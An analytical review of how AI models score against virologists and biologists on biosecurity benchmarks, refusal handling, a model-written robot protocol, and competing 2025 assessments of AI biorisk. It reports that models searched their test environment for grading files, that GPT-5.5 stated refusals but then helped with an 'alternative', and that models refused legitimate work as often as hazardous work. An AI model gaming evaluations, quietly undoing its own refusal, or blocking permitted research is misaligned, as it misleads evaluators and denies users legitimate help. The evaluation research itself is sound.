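All-or-nothing marking gives the experts a lower score than ordinary exam marking would. Suppose every question had five statements and a candidate had the same, independent chance of judging each one correctly. To get 22% of the questions entirely right, as the experts did, the candidate would need to judge about 74% of the statements correctly, since 0.74⁵ is about 0.22. The same calculation gives about 85% for o3 and 91% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

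| | Questions entirely right | Individual statements right, under these assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 22.1% | About 74% |
| o3 | 43.8% | About 85% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 61% | About 91% |

The right-hand column is only a rough guide, because real questions vary in length and their statements are connected. It does show that someone can know a good deal of virology and still score 22%. It also shows that the marking widens the models' lead over the experts. o3 scored twice as high as the experts, but the estimated shares of statements judged correctly are closer, at 85% for o3 and 74% for the experts.

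The format can explain why the models outscored the experts only if it lowers experts' scores more than models' scores. It might, because researchers rarely solve problems by ticking every true statement in a list, and someone who has found the main cause of a failure may not bother to check the remaining options. But models also score lower in this format than in the alternatives, so SecureBio did not choose one that suits them. The best way to settle the question would be to have experts and models write out their answers, and have graders score them without knowing which are which.

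Effort is harder to assess. Experts may think less about each question on a difficult test than about a failed experiment of their own, while a model works as thoroughly on the last question as on the first. If effort explained the whole gap, though, the most diligent experts should have stayed ahead. A few did beat o3, but none beat GPT-5.5 a year later. Lack of effort is therefore a less convincing explanation, although the whole panel may have spent less time on each question than they would on a real problem.

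Some of the test's answers may also be open to dispute, because the questions are so specialised that, as Ho and Berg observe, they approach the limits of expert consensus. The average expert got 78% of the questions wrong, but in some of those cases may have had good reasons to disagree with the reviewers. If so, the models are better than individuals at predicting what a group of virologists would agree on. That would still be useful to someone with a failed experiment, since the consensus is usually the best place to start, but only another experiment could show whether the consensus was right about what happened.

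### Shortcuts and the 2026 revision

A model might also score well by noticing patterns in the answer options. In a carelessly written quiz, for example, the correct statements may be longer and more carefully worded than the incorrect ones, so a candidate who spots this can do well without knowing the subject. Researchers can check for this problem by showing a model only the options, without the description of the experiment. If it still scores well, it must be using something other than that description.

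SecureBio released a revised test, VCT-v2, on 24 July 2026 and describes it as more resistant to shortcuts. It has 279 questions, 43 fewer than the original. The number with images fell from 221 to 172, while the number without images rose from 101 to 107, so at least six of the text-only questions must be either new or rewritten from questions that had an image.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both the original test and the revised version, which suggests that little of its original score came from the shortcuts SecureBio removed.

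This is good evidence, but only about one model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The two versions may also differ in other ways. For example, VCT-v2 has a smaller share of questions with images. If models do worse on those questions, this would have raised the score and could have hidden a drop caused by the missing shortcuts. SecureBio may also have overlooked some shortcuts, which would inflate the scores on both versions equally.

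By 2026, several models from different companies were well ahead of virologists on the revised text-only questions, which were designed to resist shortcuts. In Reflection's results, six models with published weights scored between about 50% and 56%, compared with 21.1% for the virologists.

We can't infer from either set of results how much the models of 2024 and 2025 depended on shortcuts, since a weaker model might rely on them more. This uncertainty matters more for some models than others. o3's score would fall to the experts' average only if half of its correct answers came from shortcuts, which seems unlikely. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share would be about a third. GPT-4o scored so close to the median expert that even a small advantage from shortcuts could account for its position.

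The evidence that the best models beat most virologists is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly when they first did so. Running GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on VCT-v2 would be a simple way to check the date, if the original versions of these models are still available.

### What a high score means for someone in a laboratory

SecureBio says the VCT measures whether a model can give specialised advice about standard laboratory methods, not how hazardous the model is. Judging risk from the results requires further assumptions about the person who asks for the advice.

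One objection to the test is that anyone able to ask such detailed questions must already be an expert. In the test, a virologist has chosen which facts to include and supplied a clear image. A beginner might leave out the crucial detail or not notice that anything had gone wrong. SecureBio partly accepts this but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can take a beginner to the points where experts usually have to step in, which are the points the questions cover.

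The reply is plausible, but the VCT can't test it because every question is a single exchange, which Cai names as one of the test's limits. In a real conversation, a model could ask for the missing detail and be more useful than its score suggests. It could also be less useful, because a beginner might misunderstand a correct answer. Later trials gave novices access to models and measured how well the novices answered similar questions.

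The most alarming interpretation appeared in AI Frontiers, where Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that only a few hundred people from the top virology programmes have had the skills to make a biological weapon, and that none of them has wanted to cause a pandemic. They conclude that if models give those skills to hundreds of millions of users, the probability of a deliberate release rises by orders of magnitude.

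That conclusion would follow if users lacked only advice. Even with perfect advice, they would still need materials, equipment, practical skill and the determination to continue through months of failure. If only a tiny fraction of users could meet those requirements, the increase in risk would be much smaller than the increase in the number of people who can get advice. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves say that no freely available model could create and release a virus for someone with no expertise. Their argument gives a reason to worry that the risk is rising, but the test scores can't be used to measure by how much.

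They make a better point about how developers use the results. They say some companies have begun to set their thresholds of concern so high that real virologists would fall below them. For instance, a company that starts to worry only when a model scores 50% would have to regard the average virologist, who scores 22%, as no cause for concern, even though a trained virologist obviously has skills that could do serious damage. Either the threshold is too high or the test leaves out much of what makes a virologist capable, and both may well be true. In either case, a developer would struggle to justify a safety threshold from this test alone.

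SecureBio also asked some of the virologists who had worked on the test how a model that could match their performance would affect their research. Almost all of them expected it to make them much more productive. All of them said they did not currently use language models in their work.

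## Later tests of human pathogens, molecular biology and laboratory work by agents

Since the virology test, SecureBio has built three more knowledge benchmarks and a set of agentic tests, and released models have outscored the typical specialist on all of them. These scores make it less likely that the virology result, which came from one set of questions in one format, depended on a peculiarity of that test. The size of the models' lead depends heavily on who the specialists were, what they had to do, and how testers count refusals.

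### Three more knowledge benchmarks

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 questions on practical laboratory work with certain influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses. According to SecureBio, a panel of experts identified these viruses as especially open to misuse. The test fills a gap left by the VCT, from which SecureBio excluded overtly hazardous material. A model could in principle have been good at everyday virology but poor at the virology that matters most for security.

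The 200 questions in the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) cover much more ordinary work, such as cutting DNA with enzymes, getting it into bacteria and detecting proteins. Any molecular biology laboratory uses these methods all the time, so specialists ought to be hard to beat on this test.

World-Class Biology asks 96 questions about research problems so specialised that, in SecureBio's view, only a handful of people know enough to answer them. Candidates write their answers, and graders check each one against a list of points it must include and errors it must not contain.

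| Test | Questions | Format | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | Select every correct statement | 31%, above the median specialist |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | Select every correct statement | 33%, above the median specialist |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | Written answer | 14%, above the average biologist with a PhD-level background |

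The question counts and baselines come from the *Beam Model Technical Report*. On the first two tests, each specialist answered only questions from their own field, as on the VCT. Zhang and colleagues add that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. That time limit is generous for an exam but short for diagnosing a failed experiment, which scientists could normally discuss with colleagues.

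The human baselines are less precise than they look. SecureBio says that 31% *exceeds* the median specialist's score on the HPCT, while Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* uses 31% as the human score itself. The report also gives that score an uncertainty of ±0.0, which can't be right for a panel of people who each answered a few questions. These problems matter for a model that scores close to the baseline, such as 33%, but not for one that scores 60%.

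SecureBio wrote the World-Class Biology questions for a handful of leading experts but took the baseline from a broader group of biologists. A model that scores above the 14% baseline has beaten well-trained people who were mostly working outside their specialty, so the score doesn't show that it outperforms the leading experts.

### How released models score

In a report published in May 2026, Meta tested three already available models alongside its own programming model. Reflection tested 13 models with published weights later that year. The table adds GPT-5.5 for comparison, although SecureBio tested it before release, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off.

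| Model | Tested by | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World-Class Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert baseline | SecureBio | 31% | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Meta | 33.2% | 38.5% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 39.4% | 41.8% | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | Meta | 48.1% | 47.4% | – |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Reflection | 60% | 59% | 43.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Reflection | 60% | 59.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | SecureBio | 64.7% | 56.2% | 53.2% |

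Every model in the table scored above the experts, but the evidence is stronger for some models than for others. Meta's 95% confidence interval for Qwen3-Coder on the HPCT runs from about 25% to 42%, which includes the experts' 31%, so that model may be no better than they are. The interval for gpt-oss-120b starts at about 39%, clearly above the experts' score. All 13 of Reflection's models scored well above the experts, with lowest scores of 48.3% on the HPCT and 43.2% on the MBCT.

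Meta's intervals are wide because they account for both the choice of questions and variation between runs. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's HPCT score as 64.7% ± 0.2%, a range far too narrow to cover both. A different set of 100 questions on the same subject could easily move the score by several points. The narrow range shows only that the model scores about the same each time it answers these particular questions.

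So the lead extends to dangerous viruses and routine bench work. However, SecureBio modelled the HPCT and MBCT on the VCT and kept its all-or-nothing marking. If patterns in the answer options help models on one test, they could help on the others.

World-Class Biology is more informative here because models must write their own answers. Kimi K3 scored more than three times the expert baseline, and neither guessable options nor the select-all format can explain that lead. The weak point is the grading, because in Reflection's run three language models judged each answer by majority vote, and versions of all three were also among the models tested. The written marking criteria limit how much a model's grading can favor its own answers, but having biologists grade a sample would make the result more convincing.

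LAB-Bench is a public benchmark of practical research questions, including some about faulty laboratory protocols and some about DNA sequences. Meta found that all four models in its study, including gpt-oss-120b, scored below human experts on those two kinds of question. They outscored the experts only on questions about the scientific literature, and only with a search tool. A model can evidently outscore SecureBio's specialists but not the experts who took LAB-Bench. The models may be weaker at the LAB-Bench tasks, or the LAB-Bench experts may have performed better relative to the difficulty of their questions.

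Stronger models have done better on public tests. The preprint *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* covers 27 models and eight benchmarks, including parts of LAB-Bench, and reports that the best models had overtaken human experts on several of the hardest benchmarks.

Outsiders can't easily check SecureBio's three newer tests, which two of its directors, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), describe as non-public in *2025 in Review*. They also report that SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several leading developers. Keeping the questions private protects the tests, but it means that nearly everyone has to trust SecureBio's own quality control. Mueller and Donoughe say it is still an open question how scores translate into real-world risk.

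### When a model refuses to answer

Some released models refused to answer large parts of these tests. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and compared its results with those of two models already in public use. Claude Opus 4 had refused over 90% of the HPCT and more than half of the MBCT, and GPT-5.4 had refused 35% of the HPCT. Both models scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the HPCT questions they answered.

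In its text, SecureBio reports the refusal rates but not the number of correct answers, so this example uses invented counts that are consistent with the text. Each model is asked 100 questions.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 35 | 92 |
| Answered | 65 | 8 |
| Correct | 43 | 6 |
| Raw score | 43 ÷ 100 = 43% | 6 ÷ 100 = 6% |
| Refusal-corrected score | 43 ÷ 65 = 66% | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% |
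| Possible score if it had answered everything | 43% to 78% | 6% to 98% |

Even GPT-5.4's raw score is well above the specialists' 31%, so the choice of score makes little difference to that comparison. Claude Opus 4 falls far below the specialists on one measure and far above them on the other, and its possible range is so wide that the test provides almost no information about its knowledge of these viruses.

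The raw score measures the help available to someone who asks once and accepts a refusal, so it matters more for concerns about ordinary customers. The refusal-corrected score matters more for concerns about determined attackers, because it is closer to what someone could get by finding a way around the safeguards, provided that the refused questions were no harder than the rest. The two scores are close when a model refuses only a few questions. For example, Beam refused 4.9% of World-Class Biology and scored 37.9% raw and 39.8% corrected.

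Models do not refuse only the most dangerous questions, so testers cannot say what the corrected score leaves out. The tests of legitimate research tasks by Wintermute and colleagues also included 46 tasks with a concealed hazard. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that many combinations of model and software refused the legitimate work at least as often as the hazardous work.

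A model can state a refusal and still help the user. In ABLE, a SecureBio test in which agents work with protein-design software, GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run of one task, but then often researched an "alternative" that met many of the marking criteria for the original request. Testers who score such a run as zero understate the help the model gave, while those who exclude it lose the evidence that the refusal failed.

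### Public benchmarks that no longer separate the models

RAND's *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models* (Dev, Teague and colleagues, 2025) found that recent models had saturated many public biology benchmarks, and called for wider use of human baselines. A score near the top of a saturated benchmark does not show which model is better, and without a human baseline it also does not show how the models compare with people.

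Meta's results include a case where a developer relying on WMDP alone would have missed a difference between two models. On the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge with possible harmful uses, Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% and gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3%. On BioLP-Bench, where a model has to find the planted mistake in a laboratory protocol, Llama 4 Maverick scored 15.9% and gpt-oss-120b scored 25.0%, a gap much larger than the uncertainty in either score.

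RAND's conclusion also affects how to read older reassurances. If a developer reports that a new model did no better than the last one on a public test, readers can't tell from that report alone whether capabilities stopped improving or both models reached the test's ceiling.

Harder tests are still possible. *LifeSciBench*, a 2026 benchmark published by OpenAI, has about 750 tasks covering seven kinds of scientific work in seven areas of the life sciences. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. The best of five models, GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1% of the tasks, and there were 171 tasks that no model passed. These results leave plenty of room for improvement, although whether 36% is a poor score depends on how working scientists would do.

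### What ABC-Bench asks an agent to do

An AI agent that answers questions well may still be unable to finish a piece of work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on three tasks that need both biology and programming. In each, the agent submits a finished product, which a program scores.

In the fragment design task, the agent must divide a long DNA sequence into pieces that a commercial supplier could make and a laboratory could rejoin. In the robot task, it writes code for a liquid-handling robot, which measures and mixes small volumes, to join the pieces. Models scored lowest on the remaining task, which concerns the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and three of the eight models refused it entirely.

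The human comparison group were biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work, and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each one they finished, and could not use AI. They spent 175 hours on the tests in total, and nine to 13 people completed each task.

All eight models outperformed the median expert on every task they answered. The table gives their average scores, out of 1, on the first two tasks. The fourth column gives the fragment design scores with refusals counted as zero.

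| Model | Fragment design, refusals excluded | Share refused | Fragment design, refusals as zero | Robot code, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.33 | – | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0% | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 | 52% | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 58% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0% | 0.94 | 1.00 |
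| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 28% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0% | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 1% | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly whenever it attempted fragment design, but because it sometimes refused, a user would have got less help from it than from Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that never refused. When refusals are scored as zero, Claude Opus 4 matches the experts.

### How good the human scores were

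The published percentiles show that the experts' scores on fragment design were very uneven. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75, higher than seven of the 12 experts (58%), and Qwen3.5 scored 0.76, higher than 11 of them (92%). Four experts must therefore have scored about 0.75, and one scored higher. The average across all 12 was 0.33, so those five earned almost all the points, and the other seven scored at or near zero.

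The median expert scored almost zero on this task, so even a poor answer would have beaten the median. The five experts who produced working designs averaged about 0.8, which is within the range of the models' scores. On this evidence, the models are as good as a competent specialist and much more reliable than a group of specialists. That is a more modest result than comparing 0.33 with 0.96 suggests.

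Programming probably explains a good part of the failures. Liu and colleagues corrected simple errors such as bad indentation before scoring, but they still found faulty program logic alongside the biological mistakes. They also concede that an expert would normally use a dedicated DNA design tool instead of writing a script. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models outpaced people most consistently at coding.

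The experts and the models took different versions of the test because Liu and colleagues revised the tasks after the experts had finished. The experts' instructions contained more hints about method, which should have helped them. But in the fragment design task, the experts had to write a function that would work on any sequence, while a model had to submit the finished fragments for the sequence it was given and could inspect them first. It is unclear which difference mattered more.

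The robot task has less of this ambiguity. Even the lowest-scoring model beat all but one of the experts, and two models got full marks in every run. Still, few biologists program laboratory robots by hand, and the machine's programming manual is public. A fairer trial would let specialists use their usual tools, as Liu and colleagues recommend.

Later models have nearly saturated the fragment design test. Reflection's tests used a stricter rule that gave no partial credit, yet 11 of 13 models solved all ten sequences at least once in three attempts, and three models succeeded on every attempt. Beam and Inkling 1T searched their working environment for files that might reveal how the test was graded. They found nothing useful, so their scores remain valid, but with careless file permissions the test could have measured something other than skill at fragment design.

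Agents do less well when a job requires specialised scientific software and many dependent decisions. According to Mueller and Donoughe's summary of ABLE, agents could use protein-design tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a whole workflow. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), had a compatible result. The seven agents it tested could manage the first steps with such tools, which might lower the expertise a user needs. The researchers recommended targeted tests of whether agents can also produce designs.

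### Running the robot code in a laboratory

In June 2025, SecureBio's team had OpenAI's o4-mini, in its high-effort setting, write code for a real liquid-handling robot, because code that works in a simulator may fail on a physical machine. They used a standard commercial kit and the harmless test DNA that comes with it.

A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, webcam photographs of the robot's deck, and a list of where each ingredient was and how concentrated the DNA was. The model had to work out the volumes and write the code. When the code would not load, the assistant passed on only the exact error message. The errors were mostly wrong names for equipment or wrong commands for the robot's gripper, and the model consistently fixed them in one try.

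Once a script loaded without errors, the assistant ran it unchanged. The team did this three times, and each time sequencing confirmed that the DNA had joined correctly.

Three successes in three attempts are encouraging but give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since the result would be unsurprising even if the true rate were only about 50%. The kit's test DNA is also a forgiving case, because it is included to show that the procedure works. The person still had to prepare the robot and grow the bacteria that the team used to check the product.

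The o4-mini model did better in the laboratory than in the simulated version of the task. Liu and colleagues suspect that it often failed to check its code when left alone with the simulator, while in the laboratory a person kept returning the errors to it until none were left. If so, the benchmark score understated what a patient user could achieve with an already publicly available model, even without understanding the errors.

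The experiment is relevant to the objection that written tests ignore manual skill, because a robot carried out one routine procedure using code written by a model. The result doesn't extend to growing viruses or keeping cells alive, which require much more handling and judgement. SecureBio says its findings do not show that AI has definitively lowered the threshold for making a biological weapon.

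### Old and new models in one pipeline

Scores from separate studies are hard to combine because each team tested and scored models differently. Meta tried several sets of instructions for each model and kept the best result. Liu and colleagues left refusals out of their averages, while Reflection counted them as wrong answers on the VCT, HPCT and MBCT. On fragment design, Liu and colleagues gave partial credit and Reflection did not, so Beam's 82% can't be ranked against Kimi K2.5's 0.75.

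SecureBio's public dashboard, "Trends in Biology", removes most of these differences by using the same settings for every model. According to SecureBio, it covers models from nine companies over more than three years and includes over a dozen measures, among them the VCT, ABC-Bench and a test of whether models refuse the right requests. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* records an $18,550 grant for the project in March 2025.

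Single studies usually leave out older models. Testing only this year's models shows that they can do something, but not how long models have been able to do it. If SecureBio also runs a new test on models from two years ago, it can estimate when the ability appeared in products that people were already using. A developer might then learn that a model it released after reassuring tests had outperformed specialists all along.

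A long series also makes saturation easier to spot. SecureBio combines results from different tests in a "Bio Capabilities Index", using the same method as Epoch AI's index of general AI ability. Such an index can keep tracking progress after one of its tests stops being useful, as long as harder tests replace it.

The dashboard tests every model with the same settings, which is fair but may not bring out the best performance from any of them. Meta's programming model, for example, did best on text-only biology questions when given no introductory instructions, but other models may need them. The dashboard is therefore a better guide to trends than to the most that a skilled user could get from a particular model.

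The expert baseline is also becoming less useful. GPT-5.5 beat every specialist on the VCT, HPCT and MBCT panels, so the human scores can't be used to measure further improvement in later models. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* lists measuring models that exceed all human experts as one of the field's most pressing and neglected problems.

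## Two 2025 reviews that reached opposite conclusions

In June 2025, two groups of researchers published opposite conclusions about how much risk released models add. In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments have understated the danger. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) conclude that current models pose no immediate risk.

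Both papers cover models available in 2024, but their evidence comes from different ones. Brent and McKelvey questioned Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newest model in the studies of human users that Peppin and colleagues reviewed was Claude 3. The difference matters because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the first models to outscore the median virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a similar distinction, treating one finding as a statement about the literature of its time and the other as a statement about recent models.

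### The claim that assessors understated the risk

Brent and McKelvey wrote their paper for RAND, which published the final version in December 2025. They think assessors were wrong to assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, which a chatbot couldn't supply. They also think assessors were wrong to rely on benchmarks that miss much of the help a model could give, both to beginners and to people who already have the skills.

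Brent and McKelvey's main example comes from chemistry. In 2011, a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training taught himself enough to build a bomb. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, reports that they devote a chapter to the case. In their account, the man learned mostly from online sources, chose between methods to suit his circumstances, and dealt with one unexpected problem after another. They judge that his work was more complex than the laboratory techniques people use with animal viruses.

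Brent and McKelvey use this case and past efforts to document laboratory work to identify "elements of success", which are things a technical project requires that someone could explain in words, such as how to get materials or carry out a procedure. They then talked to the three models and found that all three gave accurate guidance through a multi-step laboratory task. They expect the guidance to generalise to other tasks.

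Brent and McKelvey want new benchmarks that test models on each of these elements, and limits on who can use the most powerful models. In the June version, they conceded that better benchmarks might already be too late to make much difference.

### The claim that the evidence is too thin

Peppin and colleagues ask whether anyone has a sound theory of how AI would increase biological risk, and whether anyone has tested it properly. They first posted the review in December 2024, before the virology test came out, and presented an updated version at a conference in June 2025. Four of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or Mistral, which develop language models and so have an interest in the answer. The others came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

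The review covers two threat models. In one, an attacker uses a language model to find information and plan. In the other, the attacker uses a biological tool, an AI model trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences, to design something harmful. Each threat model covers only part of what the researchers call the biorisk chain, which runs from a person's intention, through design and laboratory work, to release.

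They set a demanding standard of evidence. A good study would measure uplift over internet access alone, under realistic conditions, and show how help at one stage changes the chance of completing the whole chain. They knew of no study that had done the second.

For the first threat model, Peppin and colleagues list four studies with human participants.

| Study | Participants | Comparison with the internet | Result, according to the review |
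|---|---|---|---|
| Students planning with several chatbots | 9–12 | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND's attack-planning teams | 45 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 | 100 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic's test of Claude 3 | Not stated | Yes | Minor uplift, significance unclear |

They summarise the table as showing that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk. That is true only of OpenAI's trial. RAND's teams scored slightly lower with a model than without one, and Anthropic did not fully report whether its result was significant. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that helped OpenAI write its tasks, was involved in three of the four studies, so the studies are less independent than they look.

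Peppin and colleagues found even less evidence about biological tools. Protein structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, have worked less well in some drug-design calculations than structures measured by experiment. Training data are scarce and expensive, and using the tools well takes expertise. The researchers infer that the risk comes mainly from states and highly skilled users. They call biological harm from AI a future risk, but add that dismissing it "would be irresponsible".

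The most serious gap in the review is laboratory troubleshooting, an ability on which released models had just beaten specialists. The review discusses troubleshooting briefly under other threat models and says that few studies exist. It cites the Virology Capabilities Test as one possible approach but does not give the results. Its conclusion that there is no immediate risk therefore rests on studies of information and planning, and on the weaknesses of biological tools.

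They also recommend focusing on models built for biology, because a language model without specialised biological data seems unlikely to be dangerous. The virology results count against this advice, since general-purpose models, and even one built for programming, matched or beat the specialists.

*How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers' own findings soon made the review outdated. For instance, Anthropic reported in May 2025 that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high on a planning exercise as people without it. Ho and Berg give the internet-only score as 25%, so the group with the model would have scored about 63%. They also complain that Anthropic did not publish its marking scheme, which makes the result hard to interpret.

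This reply shows that the review's conclusion about "current" models was already out of date when the conference version appeared. It doesn't provide the requested evidence about the whole chain, because the exercise was also text-based.

### What "tacit knowledge" covers

Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people can't easily put into words. Once someone has written it down, it is no longer tacit, so by this definition nothing a chatbot writes can be tacit knowledge.

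Test makers use the term "tacit knowledge" more loosely. OpenAI has a set of tacit knowledge questions whose answers are obscure to anyone outside the field. To find the answers, an outsider would have to track down the researchers who wrote the relevant papers or know the right people. Such knowledge may be unpublished, but an expert could explain it over the phone.

High scores on these tests are good evidence that models have a lot of this explainable know-how. Götting suggested to Transformer that people may call it tacit only because they, unlike language models, cannot keep so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, also says models can help substitute for knowledge that used to take decades to acquire.

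Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, thinks this leaves out most of what matters. In a talk described by George Mason University (2024), she had already argued that AI does not remove the knowledge barrier, because new tools require new expertise. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she criticises analysts who reduce tacit knowledge to tips that someone could write down. She does not name Brent and McKelvey, but the criticism applies to them. She writes that some skills are unconscious, so even the people who have them couldn't describe them. Teams also develop shared knowledge that no single member has, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up.

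Her evidence comes from the Soviet weapons programme. A plant in Kazakhstan received detailed written procedures and samples for a weapon that a Russian institute had designed, but took five years to produce it. The staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took another three years of experiments.

The Soviet case is strong evidence that documents are not enough for industrial-scale production, but weaker evidence about what a small group could do in a laboratory. The staff could also have asked a model why a batch had failed, which they couldn't do with documents, though they would still have had to run experiments to test its answer.

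The Norwegian case shows that a determined beginner can learn from practice without a teacher, but it has two weaknesses. The man didn't use a chatbot, so we can't infer from his success how much one would add. He also worked in chemistry, where a trace of contamination usually does little harm, as Olvera points out in *Tacit Knowledge*. In biology, a stray microbe multiplies and can take over a culture within hours.

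Olvera, who writes for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, offers the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as a counterexample. It had about $1 billion and a team of specialists, but its biological attack harmed nobody because of a series of practical mistakes. One reader with laboratory experience replied that the cult was unusually incompetent, and that first-year university courses teach much of the technique Olvera describes. With so few cases, either side can find one that supports its argument. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to say whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people.

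Even if Ouagrham-Gormley and Olvera are right, their argument is mostly reassuring about beginners. Most of the biosecurity experts that Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers. A trained virologist already has the manual skills and might need help only with an unfamiliar method. Brent and McKelvey therefore have a good point in objecting to assessments that overlook how AI could help skilled people.

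### From a correct answer to a finished experiment

The conversations in Brent and McKelvey's paper are evidence that three released models could explain a laboratory task correctly, but not that a beginner could carry it out. The researchers asked the questions themselves and knew what a successful project requires, whereas a beginner might miss a critical error in the answer, as Ouagrham-Gormley says. Such conversations also can't measure uplift, because they have no comparison group.

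Still, explanations alone could make a large difference to a long task. Suppose making a hard cheese takes ten steps, and a beginner with a cookbook has an 80% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If a chatbot raises the chance at each step to 90%, the overall chance more than triples to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

But suppose one of the ten steps depends on touch, so beginners get it right only 5% of the time and the chatbot can't help. The overall chance of success is then about 0.7% with the cookbook (0.8⁹ × 0.05) and about 1.9% with the chatbot (0.9⁹ × 0.05). The chatbot still nearly triples the success rate, but about 98% of beginners fail even with its help.

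These invented numbers show why both sides can be partly right. Brent and McKelvey focus on the steps that a good explanation makes easier, while Peppin and colleagues stress that one remaining obstacle can keep the overall chance low. Neither calculation allows for repeated attempts. Someone with time and spare materials could fail at the difficult step many times and still finish, if they could tell each time that it had gone wrong.

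Access to a laboratory is another possible obstacle. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and materials. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, quotes an article McKelvey co-wrote, which acknowledges such barriers but describes them as "falling apart". Both could be true, since a small group can grow quickly, but neither the estimates nor the quotation gives the growth rate needed to judge the risk.

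### What missing evidence can show

A failure to find uplift counts against it only to the extent that the study would probably have found it. Suppose that, before a trial, a moderate benefit from a chatbot and no benefit at all seem equally likely. The trial has a one-in-three chance of detecting a real benefit and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If it finds nothing significant, the probability of a real benefit falls from 50% to about 41%:

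0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 0.95) ≈ 0.41

Here, 0.67 is the chance of missing a real benefit and 0.95 is the chance of finding nothing when there is no benefit. If a larger trial with an 80% chance of detecting the benefit also found nothing, the probability that the benefit is real would fall to about 17%.

The RAND and OpenAI experiments were closer to the small trial in their ability to detect moderate effects, so they can't support the review's strongest statement, that publicly available models do not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet. Elsewhere in the review, Peppin and colleagues make the weaker claim that the literature doesn't support a significant increase, which the small studies do justify.

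Published evidence may also be scarce for reasons unrelated to the size of the risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment prepared for an intergovernmental summit, attributes the scarcity to secrecy and bans on testing as well as poor evaluations. Because important information about attackers and what holds them back is confidential, outsiders would see little direct evidence even if the danger were considerable.

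This helps Brent and McKelvey less than it might seem, because weak studies are compatible with either a large or a small effect. Showing that the effect is large still requires measuring it.

### Who has to prove what

Better experiments could resolve the factual disagreements over how much manual skill the work requires and how much a model helps beyond what the internet already provides, but not the disagreement over what developers and governments should do in the meantime.

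Peppin and colleagues introduce their conclusion with Carl Sagan's maxim that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Cohere applies a similar standard to its own products. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's policy of focusing on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". Ouagrham-Gormley also opposes regulation as a first response and wants it to be based on studies of what scientists can really do with AI. She warns that exaggerated fears have led to costly, ineffective programmes and could hold back useful medical research.

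Sagan's maxim applies to the claim that a chatbot could enable a lone beginner to cause an epidemic, but not to the more ordinary claim that a patient adviser with expert knowledge helps people with difficult technical work. Even that help could be serious if the person receiving it had some training.

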